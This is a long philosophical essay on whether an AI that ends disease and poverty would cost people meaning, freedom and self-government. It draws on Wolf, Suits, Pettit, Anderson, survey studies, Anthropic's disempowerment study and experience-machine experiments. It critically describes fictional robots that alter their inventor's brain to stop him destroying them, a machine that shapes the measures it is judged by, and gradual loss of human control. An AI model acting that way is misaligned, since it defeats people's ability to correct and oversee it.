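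In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the American philosopher Susan Wolf argues that meaning comes from caring about worthwhile things and actively engaging with them. In an earlier essay, she describes "the Blob", who spends every day in front of the television with a beer and isn't really engaged with anything. A woman whose whole life revolves around her goldfish is engaged, but with something that doesn't deserve so much devotion. A woman with no work to do can still engage with worthwhile things by reading Austen attentively and loving her friends, and Wolf's theory doesn't require that anyone need her to do so.

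Thaddeus Metz, another leading writer on the subject, sets a higher standard. As Bostrom presents Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom concedes that life in deep utopia would not meet this requirement. If he is right, the loss of meaning is inherent in deep utopia, because people cannot produce value that depends on them when nothing depends on human effort.

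Bostrom may be conceding too much. When the idle woman makes her friends laugh, she produces something of value, even if a machine would have told them funnier jokes in her absence. Metz's standard rules out her life only if producing value means leaving the world better than it would otherwise have been. That seems too strict for ordinary lives, since a nurse who comforts a patient has done something worthwhile even if a colleague would have done it just as well.

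Bostrom calls his theory "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Roughly, he thinks a purpose gives a person's life meaning if it is large enough to shape most of that life and she has a strong reason to adopt it that comes from beyond her everyday existence. Drinking tea and reading novels do not qualify by themselves. But she could devote her life to loving and appreciating what is good, and Bostrom asks why this wouldn't be enough. He thinks deep utopia would offer better opportunities for it than our world does.

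The idea that life can have meaning when nothing depends on human effort has a long history. Aristotle considered contemplation the highest activity partly because people love it for its own sake and nothing further comes of it. Augustine ended *The City of God* by describing a heaven in which people rest, see, love and praise. Nobody there needs their help, yet Christians do not usually conclude that eternal life will be meaningless.

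So Wolf can find meaning in the woman's present life, while Bostrom would probably want it to have a larger purpose. If she became a contemplative, she might satisfy both of them but would still fall short of Metz's standard on the strict reading. The theories also disagree about a doctor who saves hundreds of lives but is bored by her work. She produces a great deal of value, but Wolf would say her life lacks meaning because she doesn't care about what she does.

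Metz's emphasis on results fits our admiration for people like Mandela, who changed his country. But if a campaigner against apartheid had worked just as hard and died in prison having achieved nothing, few people would call her life meaningless. This suggests that results are not essential to meaning. It offers only limited support for the bargain, though, because she was still trying to right a serious wrong, and people under the bargain would have no such wrong to fight.

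### If the machine finds the cure first

Suppose a scientist has spent twenty years looking for a cure for a disease that kills 10,000 people a year. She would have found one in another ten years, but a machine finds it tonight and saves the 100,000 people who would have died in the meantime. The patients lose nothing, and she can still study how the cure works. But she will not be the first to discover it, and she will never cure anybody with it.

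Lederman grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well, and he dreaded a future in which machines left nothing for people to discover. He changed his mind by thinking about Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. If historians learned that an alien had found it thousands of years earlier, we would not think Fleming's life any worse. Lederman concludes that being first doesn't matter and that a discovery is valuable for what it brings about: the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself and the practical problems it solves.

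But the alien in this example never brought penicillin to Earth, so Fleming still saved lives, whereas the machine saves the scientist's patients before she can. Susan Wolf describes a scientist in almost this position, who learns of a medical breakthrough just weeks before his own research would have produced the same results. Wolf suggests he may feel that his life's work has come to nothing, even though it was worthwhile. Fleming's case shows that being first to make a discovery has little value, but the scientist could still reasonably regret that she will not be the one who helped.

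Lederman accepts that this is a loss. He thinks service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself. Karl Marx went further in his 1844 notebooks, where he wrote that people fully realise their nature by producing what others need. But Lederman denies that losing needed work would make the world worse on balance, and he thinks it narcissistic to lament the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. The scientist seems bound to agree. If she delayed the machine's announcement for ten years so that she could make her contribution, 100,000 people would die, and her wish to help them is itself a reason not to delay it.

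Losing most jobs would also take away less meaning than losing medical research would. Lederman describes Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan. Luo could not find a job that left him time for himself, so he cycled to Tibet and began reading philosophy. His 2021 post "Lying Flat is Justice" became popular with overworked young people across China.

Understanding might still be worthwhile even if the machine succeeded. Lederman thinks some truths are worth grasping even if someone else grasped them first, and he reports that the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh expects machines to change our idea of what mathematics is. Perhaps mathematicians would come to value understanding a proof over finding it. But Lederman fears that a superintelligence's work would be as alien to us as ours is to a cockroach. If the cure depended on biology that no human could follow, the scientist would not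 even have the consolation of understanding it.

### Could people live for games?

Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose has a predecessor in *The Grasshopper* (Suits, 2005), a philosophical dialogue first published in 1978. Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but refuses to carry it there. Suits's hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who would rather starve than stop playing and work for the winter.

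Suits' character the Grasshopper imagines a utopia where, as Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* puts it, an army of docile robots meets every material need. Nobody would have to work, and scientists would have nothing left to discover, so he concludes that the only thing left worth doing would be to play. Suits thought that art would disappear too, but Archer and Wildman point out in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia* that some games are themselves works of art or require players to appreciate art.

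The conclusion is less restrictive than it sounds, because Suits uses the word "game" broadly. A man who builds his own house when the robots would give him one is playing a game, and so is a scientist who works on a solved problem without looking up the answer. Lederman prefers to call these "artificial projects" and includes the race to the South Pole among them. Suits's utopians could therefore do much of what we do now, but only because they chose to.

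The Irish philosopher John Danaher developed the idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He welcomes the end of work, and Lederman quotes his view that work is "bad for most people most of the time". Danaher considers a future where people merge with machines to stay useful, but prefers one where they leave practical matters to the machines and spend their lives on games and other low-stakes pursuits. He argues that they could still acquire skills, form friendships and show moral virtue. Chess players already do some of this, and Lederman notes that the game is more popular than ever, over twenty years after a computer beat the world champion.

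Some people will still feel that a life of games is trivial. According to Research Outreach's account of the philosopher Deborah Vossen's work, the Grasshopper's disciples, the ants, reject his utopia because "Work is important. Games are not." Suits took this worry seriously and ended the dialogue with the Grasshopper's vision of people who discover that they have been playing games all along and decide that such lives are hardly worth living. Some of them persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones and that old scientific problems need solving again.

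A game can matter to its players even if its goal is trivial. Nobody needs a marathon runner to be at the finishing line, but getting there is hard, and she may rightly be proud of it. If she ran the same distance to bring medicine to a village that had no other way of getting it, the run would be just as hard, but most of us would think it more meaningful. Danaher's utopia could keep the achievement of the ordinary marathon but not the additional meaning of the second run. That would be a real loss, though it would not make the ordinary marathon worthless.

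Players also have to care about winning. The Marginalian (2026) recounts Suits's description of triflers, who follow the rules of a game but ignore its goal, and so spoil it for everyone else. Experience suggests that knowing nothing depended on the result would not turn all utopians into triflers, since adults already cry over football matches that have no practical effect on their lives.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive as easily as Bostrom supposes. Competitions might become dull if a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift after a year's training, though most people who enter marathons already know they will not win. Sports whose point includes danger are a harder case. Bostrom briefly mentions zones in which utopia would be suspended, where a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. Alexander likes the idea but asks what should happen if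 the dying climber changes her mind and shouts for help. It would be monstrous to ignore her, but if the system always rescued climbers who called for help, it would remove the danger that the zone was meant to restore.

Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, argues that we cannot imagine the culture of a world without needs, and therefore have no good reason to accept that its games would be the ideal of existence. Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), takes the underlying principle to be that a utopia can motivate us only if it is intelligible. Yorke's argument is reasonable for games that might fill a thousand years, but we can judge without picturing those games that people can enjoy chess, mountaineering and carpentry when nobody needs them to.

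### Do people in rich countries have less meaning?

If being needed gives life meaning, people might feel that their lives had less meaning as their countries grew richer. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener tested a similar idea in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014), using the 2007 Gallup World Poll of more than 140,000 people in 132 countries. Gallup asked people how satisfied they were with life, whether it had "an important purpose or meaning" and whether religion was an important part of their day, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*.

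Oishi and Diener found that people in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had meaning. People in poor countries were also more religious, which accounted for part of the difference in meaning, even when the researchers took account of education, birth rates and individualism.

A more recent survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries found a similar pattern. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that meaning tends to be lower where income per head is higher. They say they are not claiming that wealth reduces meaning, and suggest that the decline of religion in rich countries may explain much of the pattern. Israel fits this suggestion. Christianity Today points out that it is unusually religious for a rich country and has the third-highest average for meaning,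 while less religious Sweden and Britain are near the bottom.

Oishi found that Americans who were more satisfied with life also tended to find it more meaningful. The opposite pattern appears only when researchers compare whole countries, which also differ in language, family life and much else, so it would be a mistake to conclude that hardship makes individual lives meaningful. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of such findings, offers the explanation that people turn to religion to cope with misery, so religion is strongest where life is hardest. If so, ending misery might weaken religion and, with it, many people's sense of meaning. That loss would be a causal effect of ending misery, and Israel's example suggests that prosperity need not produce it.

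These surveys also record only whether people *feel* that their lives have meaning, and the Gallup poll's yes-or-no question measures this crudely. More importantly, nobody in the surveys lived in a world without need. A Swede may live in a generous welfare state, but she probably still has a job, and her children and ageing parents may depend on her.

A closer comparison might be paying someone else to do the housework. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) cites research showing that people who pay others to do chores they dislike become happier, but do not necessarily find more meaning in life. Bostrom expects roughly the same of deep utopia, on a much larger scale. But housework is rarely a major source of meaning, and people who hire a cleaner can spend the time they save with their families.

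### What could make up for the loss?

Bostrom suggests that pleasure and beauty might compensate for a lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not explain how to weigh the different goods in a life against one another, which we would need to know to judge whether they compensate enough. He adds that Bostrom shows that one plausible theory of meaning is compatible with utopia but does not systematically defend that theory against its rivals.

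How we combine pleasure and meaning can change which life we judge better. Suppose a typical life today scores 5 for pleasure and 6 for meaning, while a life in deep utopia scores 20 for pleasure and 1 for meaning. If we add the scores, utopia wins by 21 to 11. If we multiply them, because we think pleasure is worth little in a life without meaning, today's life wins by 30 to 20. Nobody can measure pleasure and meaning this precisely, but the example shows that two people could agree about everything life in utopia would contain and still disagree about whether it was better.

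Lederman thinks that love, friendship and new works of art would more than compensate for the loss of work. He doesn't offer a method for weighing these gains against the loss either, but he describes people who have lived through a smaller exchange of this kind. In his parents-in-law's valley in the Italian Alps, the local dialects are dying out. These dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnuts that are dried and then boiled, and one village has a "bread street" lined with chestnut trees. People mourn this way of life, but the old don't want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. So it can be reasonable to grieve for something and still be glad, on balance, that it has gone.

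The villagers' verdict deserves some weight because they know both ways of life, whereas people born into deep utopia would know only one. Robin Hanson, in his review on the blog Overcoming Bias, expects those people to have very different values from ours, and complains that Bostrom mostly asks what would satisfy people like Bostrom. Other societies have cared more about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Utopians might see our wish to be useful as an odd custom of our culture. Lederman expects future generations to live happily even if nobody needs their work, but his parents raised him to contribute to society, and he doubts that he could adapt.

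## Is it a loss to be well looked after but no longer in charge?

People whose work nobody needs could still run their own lives and help run their countries, as many pensioners do. But a system able to end disease and poverty might also make better decisions than they can. If it took over those decisions, people would be safe and comfortable but no longer in charge. Novelists imagined such a system long before anyone could try to build one.

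### The Inquisitor and the humanoids

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother a story in which Christ returns to sixteenth-century Seville. The Grand Inquisitor, an old cardinal who burns heretics, has Christ arrested and visits his cell that night to tell him he was wrong to resist the devil in the wilderness. Christ refused to turn stones into bread, to throw himself from the temple for angels to catch him, or to rule the kingdoms of the world, because he wanted people to follow him freely. The Inquisitor's Church has instead given people bread, wonders to believe in and an authority to obey.

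He defends this by arguing that people cannot be both free and fed, because they will never learn to share. He also claims that most people find it a torment to decide for themselves what is right, and long for someone to take their freedom away. He concludes that anyone who really loved them would do so.

An AI that produced plenty for everybody would undermine the claim about bread, since nobody would have to obey to eat. The claim about conscience is harder to dismiss. A man who has to decide whether doctors should keep his unconscious mother alive may well wish someone else would decide. But he need not want anyone else to decide whom he marries. The Inquisitor's conduct also weakens his argument, because he lets people believe they are still obeying Christ. If they were as glad to lose their freedom as he says, he could presumably tell them the truth.

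In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots take away people's freedom without asking them. The robots, called humanoids, arrive in a small American town with the directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They cook, clean and build for everyone, but they also stop people from driving or using sharp tools, because people might hurt themselves. When the humanoids' inventor tries to destroy them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that he never invented anything. The hero, Underhill, is so afraid of the same operation that he tells them he is perfectly happy.

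Williamson's story suggests that a guardian required to prevent all harm has no natural point at which to stop, because almost everything worth doing carries some risk. No one can be both guaranteed against every harm and free to choose things that might harm them. That loss of freedom is unavoidable only when safety is defined this strictly. Doctors can wipe out malaria without taking away anyone's kitchen knives. The bargain is closer to the humanoids' kind of protection, though, because it promises to end all suffering. Even a milder guardian might share the humanoids' worst habit, which is to treat unhappiness with their rule as an illness, and people would then have no effective way to object.

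### Three ways of being in charge

Being in charge can mean making one's own choices, having the capacities to make them well, or governing with other people. Someone can have any of these without the others. A prisoner may have excellent judgement but few choices. A driver who has followed a satnav for years still chooses where to go, but may no longer be able to find the way without it. In 1970s Hong Kong, people could mostly choose their own work, religion and friends, but London appointed their governor, and they could not directly elect any legislators until 1991.

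An AI could take over people's politics while leaving their private lives alone. It could also leave them every vote and choice while they gradually lost the ability to decide without asking it what to do. An objection to one of these losses may not apply to the other.

### Can a machine be a master?

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people can be unfree even when nobody stops them from doing anything. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices at will. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases every day, but only because his master lets him. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, adds that the master can control such a slave without ever interfering, because the slave will probably expect him to step in if displeased and adjust his behaviour to suit him.

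The blog essay *The Solved World* makes the same complaint about a benevolent superintelligence that manages human life. Even if the superintelligence always acted in good faith, people would have no real standing to contest its decisions.

Critics of Pettit, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that what matters is how likely other people are to interfere. Human masters are a poor test of this disagreement because their kindness is never certain. In *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the kindly Mr Shelby sells Tom to pay his debts. But the system in the bargain works as intended, so if there is still something wrong with depending on it, the problem must be more than risk. Many people would object to a law that let fathers forbid their adult daughters to travel, even if no father ever used it. The law would insult the daughters by treating them as inferiors. This supports Pettit, but it is less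 clear that a machine can insult anyone.

A machine might not be capable of domination. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate people, so a storm that traps a family indoors doesn't dominate them. If the system had no will of its own, it might seem more like the weather than a master. In that case the machine would dominate nobody, although anyone who could reprogram it would dominate everybody else.

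However, Pettit does not require an agent to be conscious. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List describe a small robot that moves around a table setting fallen cylinders upright. It counts as an agent because it registers how things are and acts to make them how they should be. A system that monitored billions of people and steered them towards health and contentment would be an agent in the same sense. People would also have a reason to adjust their behaviour to its aims, as the slave does. But they would not have to flatter it or hide their resentment to protect its pride, and having to do these things is a large part of what makes it degrading to have a master. So Pettit's argument applies to a machine without a will, but living under one would be less humiliating than slavery.

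Pettit thinks a government can avoid dominating its citizens if they share control over it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that this remedy assumes rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. Central banks are independent, but legislators can judge how well they are doing and change their mandates. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence might be useless if nobody could tell when to use it. Better tools might reveal the machine's reasoning, but Rost thinks no reform would give people real control if human minds still couldn't follow it.

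That seems too pessimistic about medicine. A patient who understands nothing about a drug can still tell whether her pain has gone, and anyone can count deaths. Rost replies that a very capable machine could anticipate and shape the measures people judge it by. That would be hard with a death rate, but much easier with something as vague as whether a country is well governed. People could probably keep control of a machine that cured them for longer than one that governed them.

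Even if the machine governed better, that would not give it a right to govern. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietician may know what her neighbour should eat without having any right to choose his dinner. One of Robert Dahl's arguments against rule by wise guardians was that no group of people has the knowledge and virtue it would need. The machine in this bargain has the knowledge and, in effect, the virtue, so a critic needs a reason for self-government that does not depend on rulers being ignorant or corrupt.

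It may be a loss because people value governing themselves, even if others would do it better. In the years before Ghana became independent, Kwame Nkrumah's newspaper carried the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." Many colonised peoples have felt the same, but they were also objecting to rule by foreigners who considered themselves superior and often exploited them. Their example shows that people may want self-government very badly, but not that they would want it as much if the alternative were a machine that treated everyone well.

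### Could everyone be equal under a machine?

The bargain promises to end inequality, and a machine could do this by giving everyone equally good health, housing and income. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson would say that equality requires much more. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), she argues that equality is mainly a relation between people in which nobody has to bow to anybody else, and that the distribution of goods matters because of how it affects this relation. A husband and wife may share a bank account, but they are not equals if she has to ask his permission to use it.

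By this standard, the bargain could still do much good. People often submit to employers, landlords and violent partners because they can't afford to leave. Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) compares many American workplaces to dictatorships. If a machine guaranteed everybody a living, people could leave such relationships, and they might face one another as equals for the first time.

But Anderson also wants people to settle their common affairs through open discussion among equals. If a machine settled everything, they would have nothing to discuss. In 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville similarly feared a mild government that would provide everything and keep its citizens in perpetual childhood. He thought equality would make this more likely, because people who are equal but isolated can turn only to the state.

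Being equally subordinate to a machine is not obviously a form of inequality. All people are equally subject to gravity, and nobody thinks gravity is their superior. If the machine were not a person, people would lose self-government rather than equality. If it were a person, it would be a ruling class with one member. If a few people secretly controlled it, everyone else would be more unequal to them than peasants ever were to a king, because kings needed peasants to grow their food.

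People might also be unable to tell whether the machine treated them as equals. Rost cites Thomas Christiano's view that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. Suppose the machine gave one town less water than another for reasons no human could follow. The decision might be fair, but the people who got less water would have to take that on trust.

### Would people stop acting and caring?

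Having less power could also change what people are like. A moral agent can act responsibly and answer for what she does, while a moral patient is anyone with moral status. Most adults are both. John Danaher, who later welcomed a life of games, argues in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* that robots will reduce people to moral patients by making them less able and less willing to act as responsible agents. After a flood today, neighbours rescue one another. If machines did all the rescuing, people would still have moral status but would no longer act to save others.

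In *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, Chan (2020) replies that Danaher needs to support two assumptions. One is that AI will not destroy us, which the bargain grants. The other is that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on AI too much for motivation and personal decisions. This is a causal claim, and people respond to help differently. With calculators, some people forget how to multiply and others learn more mathematics.

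Morality might also decline without anyone giving in to temptation. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people act through either an AI that always cooperates or one that leaves them free to cheat. Some people are selfish, while others will cooperate if they expect the same in return. The cooperative AI helps trustworthy people work together, but selfish people can exploit them, so the selfish prosper and become more common over time. The problem can disappear if people refuse to deal with anyone whose AI could cheat them. In the bargain, a single system might prevent cheating altogether, so the model is mainly a warning about a world that has only partly adopted such a system.

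The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people forget how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the Berkeley philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026) argues that the greater danger is losing the capacity to care about anything. He thinks this capacity is more basic than morality and covers more than affection or kindness, since drug cartels also care about what they do.

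Rousse divides caring into four skills, which a family decision can illustrate. A woman notices that her widowed father seems lonely, which takes receptivity. She finds the words to explain her worry to her brother. She invites their father to live with her, although she cannot know how it will turn out. Then she and her brother agree who will do what, keep their promises and make amends when they fail. An AI could find the father a companion before his daughter noticed anything. Or it could write her message, predict the best arrangement and organise the family's diaries. All this would help, and the father might be happier. But Rousse thinks the skills of caring survive only if people practise them, and the daughter would have had no practice.

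He offers no measurements to support this. People with servants are a partial test, because others have long cooked, cleaned and arranged their affairs for them. Charles Darwin had a staff of servants and still cared enough about barnacles to study them for eight years. Russell's passengers could also fall in love, or quarrel about the music. But Darwin's servants did not do his thinking or write to his friends for him, and he did not grow up with a machine that could. Children who grow up with one might be at greater risk than adults who already care about something.

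### What people already hand over

There is some evidence about how people behave with today's AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or let it take over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values. Claude models sorted the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

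About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software, which made up roughly 40% of the total and had a rate under 1%. Some users returned repeatedly for romantic messages they could send word for word. One group of conversations included the question "should I shower or eat first".

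These figures mostly describe what could have happened. The researchers found signs that people had actually acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. Typically, someone had sent a message the AI wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is probably an undercount, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could detect regret only if the user went back and told the AI. Their method also made mistakes, and users of other chatbots may behave differently. Anthropic says in its account of the study that AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

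Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. They gave much lower ratings when they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, but this is unsurprising because Sharma and colleagues used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the AI had changed or whether different people were using and rating it.

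They define the harm as believing what is false, or judging and acting against one's own values, and do not assume that people lose power whenever they defer to someone or forget a skill. A sailor who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is still in charge of where she goes. By that definition, a system that gave only advice that was true and suited to people's values might not disempower anybody. But in Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the handsome Christian wins Roxane with letters that Cyrano has written for him, and is miserable when he realises that she loves the man who wrote them. Some of the people who said "it wasn't me" might have had a similar complaint even if their messages had succeeded.

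### How a society could lose control without a coup

Individual choices to rely on AI could add up to something that nobody chose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people. Workers receive about 60% of America's GDP and consumers account for about 70% of its spending, so businesses have to produce what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to carry out a cruel order.

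If machines could do all this work, a company that kept people in important jobs would lose business to one that replaced them, and a cautious government might fall behind its rivals. Each decision to replace people would be sensible for whoever made it, but together these decisions would leave institutions with much less reason to listen to human beings. Governments could tax the machines' profits and give everybody an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

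Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their citizens. The comparison suggests only a tendency, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Angry voters might interrupt that progress. This objection matters less for the bargain, because it already assumes a very capable system.

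The people in the bargain resemble those in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, who are rich but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle even to meet their basic needs. The bargain rules this out by definition, but nobody offered it in real life could be sure of that. Being in charge is partly insurance, because people who can correct a system can protect everything else it gives them. They might keep this power even if they delegated a great deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost any realistic way of taking back control.

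### Death takes away more choices than any helper

A defender of the bargain can answer nearly all of this by pointing out how much agency people already lose. The United Nations estimates that nearly five million children under five died in 2023, and none of them will make an adult decision. Dementia destroys the capacity to decide. A girl who spends her mornings fetching water cannot be at school. *The Solved World* opposes the bargain, but it describes how people with diabetes have to count carbohydrates and insulin all day, like a second, unpaid job.

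Suppose a woman would die at thirty without the system, but with it she would live to eighty and let it make half her decisions. By a crude count, she would make forty years' worth of her own decisions instead of thirty. The system would have to take over more than five-eighths of her decisions before she made fewer of her own than she would have without it. This is a powerful reply to anyone who opposes the bargain in the name of freedom, but it is weaker for people who are already healthy and rich. If she would have lived to seventy-eight anyway, she would make fewer decisions of her own once the system took over more than one in forty.

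The calculation also treats all decisions as equally important. A woman might happily let a machine choose her lunch every day for eighty years but refuse to let it choose her husband. The calculation leaves out self-government too. Fifty more years of life under a system that no one could overrule would give her many more private choices but no more say in how her country was run.

Most importantly, the reply compares the bargain only with the world as it is, but people might prefer to have the cures without the ruler. *The Solved World* accepts that curing disease and ending poverty would be good, and objects only to a machine that then manages how people live. If the cures do not require such management, they cannot justify it. Whether they do depends partly on how people design the system. The essay doubts that setting aside some areas for human decisions would help, because areas chosen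 by a machine would be "enclosures". But people could set the limits themselves, just as a patient who agrees to an operation lets the surgeon decide where to cut but not where she should live.

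## What do people choose when they are offered such a bargain?

Nobody has yet been offered this bargain, so the evidence about what people would choose comes mostly from imaginary offers. Philosophers have argued most about one that the American philosopher Robert Nozick invented.

### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that gives people any experience they want. Users float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate their brains through electrodes, making them feel that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Users choose two years of experiences at a time, and once inside they believe it is really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. Nozick expected people to refuse, and he inferred that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

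He suggested three reasons for refusing. People want to do things as well as experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

The bargain differs from the tank because its cures would be real. It is much closer to the "result machine" Nozick also imagined, which would bring about in the world whatever results a person would have produced. The disease would really disappear, but the scientist would have done nothing to end it. Such machines disturbed Nozick because they would live our lives for us. He did not claim that people would refuse a result machine that saved millions of lives, and it would be rash to assume they would.

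Even if everyone refused the tank, it would not strictly follow that they were right to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people value wealth, but that does not make it a mistake not to value it. Nozick's argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. If nearly everybody prefers reality even when it means giving up great pleasure, the best explanation may be that contact with reality is good for people. The argument fails if something else explains their refusal better.

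### How much of the refusal is habit?

Felipe De Brigard thought that status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect, explained it better. In 2010 he reversed Nozick's offer and put it to 72 American students. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that because of a mix-up your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. A third of the students learned nothing about their real lives, a third learned that they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third learned that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

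This version has the opposite bias, because the machine is now the status quo. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias by asking students to choose for a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he will forget that he chose. The students had to say which was best for Boris, ignoring his family and everyone else.

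*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) gave people a similar story in which Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of conference slides, went back to asking people about themselves. Weijers told one group of Americans that their families and friends had all entered their own machines and would have no further contact with them.

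| The choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| For yourself, in Nozick's original wording | 79 | 16% |
| You are already inside, and know nothing about life outside | 24 | 46% |
| You are already inside, and outside you are in prison | 24 | 87% |
| You are already inside, and outside you are a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| For Boris, who would enjoy the machine far more | about 80 | 55% |
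| For Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| For yourself, in clearer wording | 140 | 42% |
| For yourself, after your family and friends have plugged in | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard's students plainly did not put reality above everything else, since half of those offered a real life in Monaco turned it down. But each group was so small that one student accounted for four percentage points. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that the students would have had to leave behind everyone they knew. A woman who stays in the machine to keep her husband is not staying out of inertia, though she may be mistaken about what he is. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends his view, adding that risk aversion may play a part and that some users of the virtual world Second Life find meaning there. But the other users of Second Life are real people, so it offers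 much of what Nozick thought the tank lacked.

Weijers's experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the refusal comes from attachment to the status quo. With Nozick's wording, 84% preferred reality to the machine, but only 45% preferred it for Boris, a stranger whose past was divided between the two. Weijers also tested versions in between, and later attributed 16 percentage points of the shift towards the machine to a clearer story with fewer distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to the stranger's divided past. Attachment to the status quo therefore accounts for at least 12 of the original 84 points, and perhaps 24 if people choose more impartially for a stranger. Slightly more than half of the refusal remains, even though Boris would enjoy reality much less.

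These figures come from different groups of students, so they are only approximate. They also rest on the assumption that a person's attachment to her own life is a distortion, which is open to question. A father who would let Boris plug in but refuses to do so himself may simply love his own children, who are not part of Boris's story. Weijers found good evidence of this. When he removed people's families from the choice, so that nobody they loved would be left outside, most people no longer wanted to stay outside.

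Other people refuse because they misunderstand the offer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who turned down Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the offer, such as that it might break down. Guido Löhr's *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* reports evidence against the idea that philosophers' training protects them from such biases. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46% showed failures of imagination, compared with 39% of other people. One philosopher, for example, refused because his girlfriend would be sad.

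Rowland's experiment supports Nozick by showing that most people give reality some weight, since more than 90% chose it when pleasure was equal. But it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for reality, which someone considering the bargain would need to know. Even a person who thinks there is only a small chance that reality matters should choose it if they give up nothing. Critics also complain that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference.

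In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested the offer that most resembles the bargain's medicine. They found that 29% of people would enter an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similar pleasure and left them in the real world. When the pill improved their general functioning instead, 89% would take it. People seem to have little objection to technology that improves their lives, as long as they still live those lives themselves.

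In a 2021 experiment at a Chinese university, Kelly Inglis described a future in which all sentient beings were connected to machines that gave them constant pure pleasure, without an imaginary world, and asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes. Some of the others may have pictured heroin addicts or thought the experience would be boring, although the description rules out boredom. Even so, very few people think pleasure and the absence of suffering are enough for a utopia, so an AI that aimed only at those two things would not give people what they want.

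### Longer lives and helpful machines

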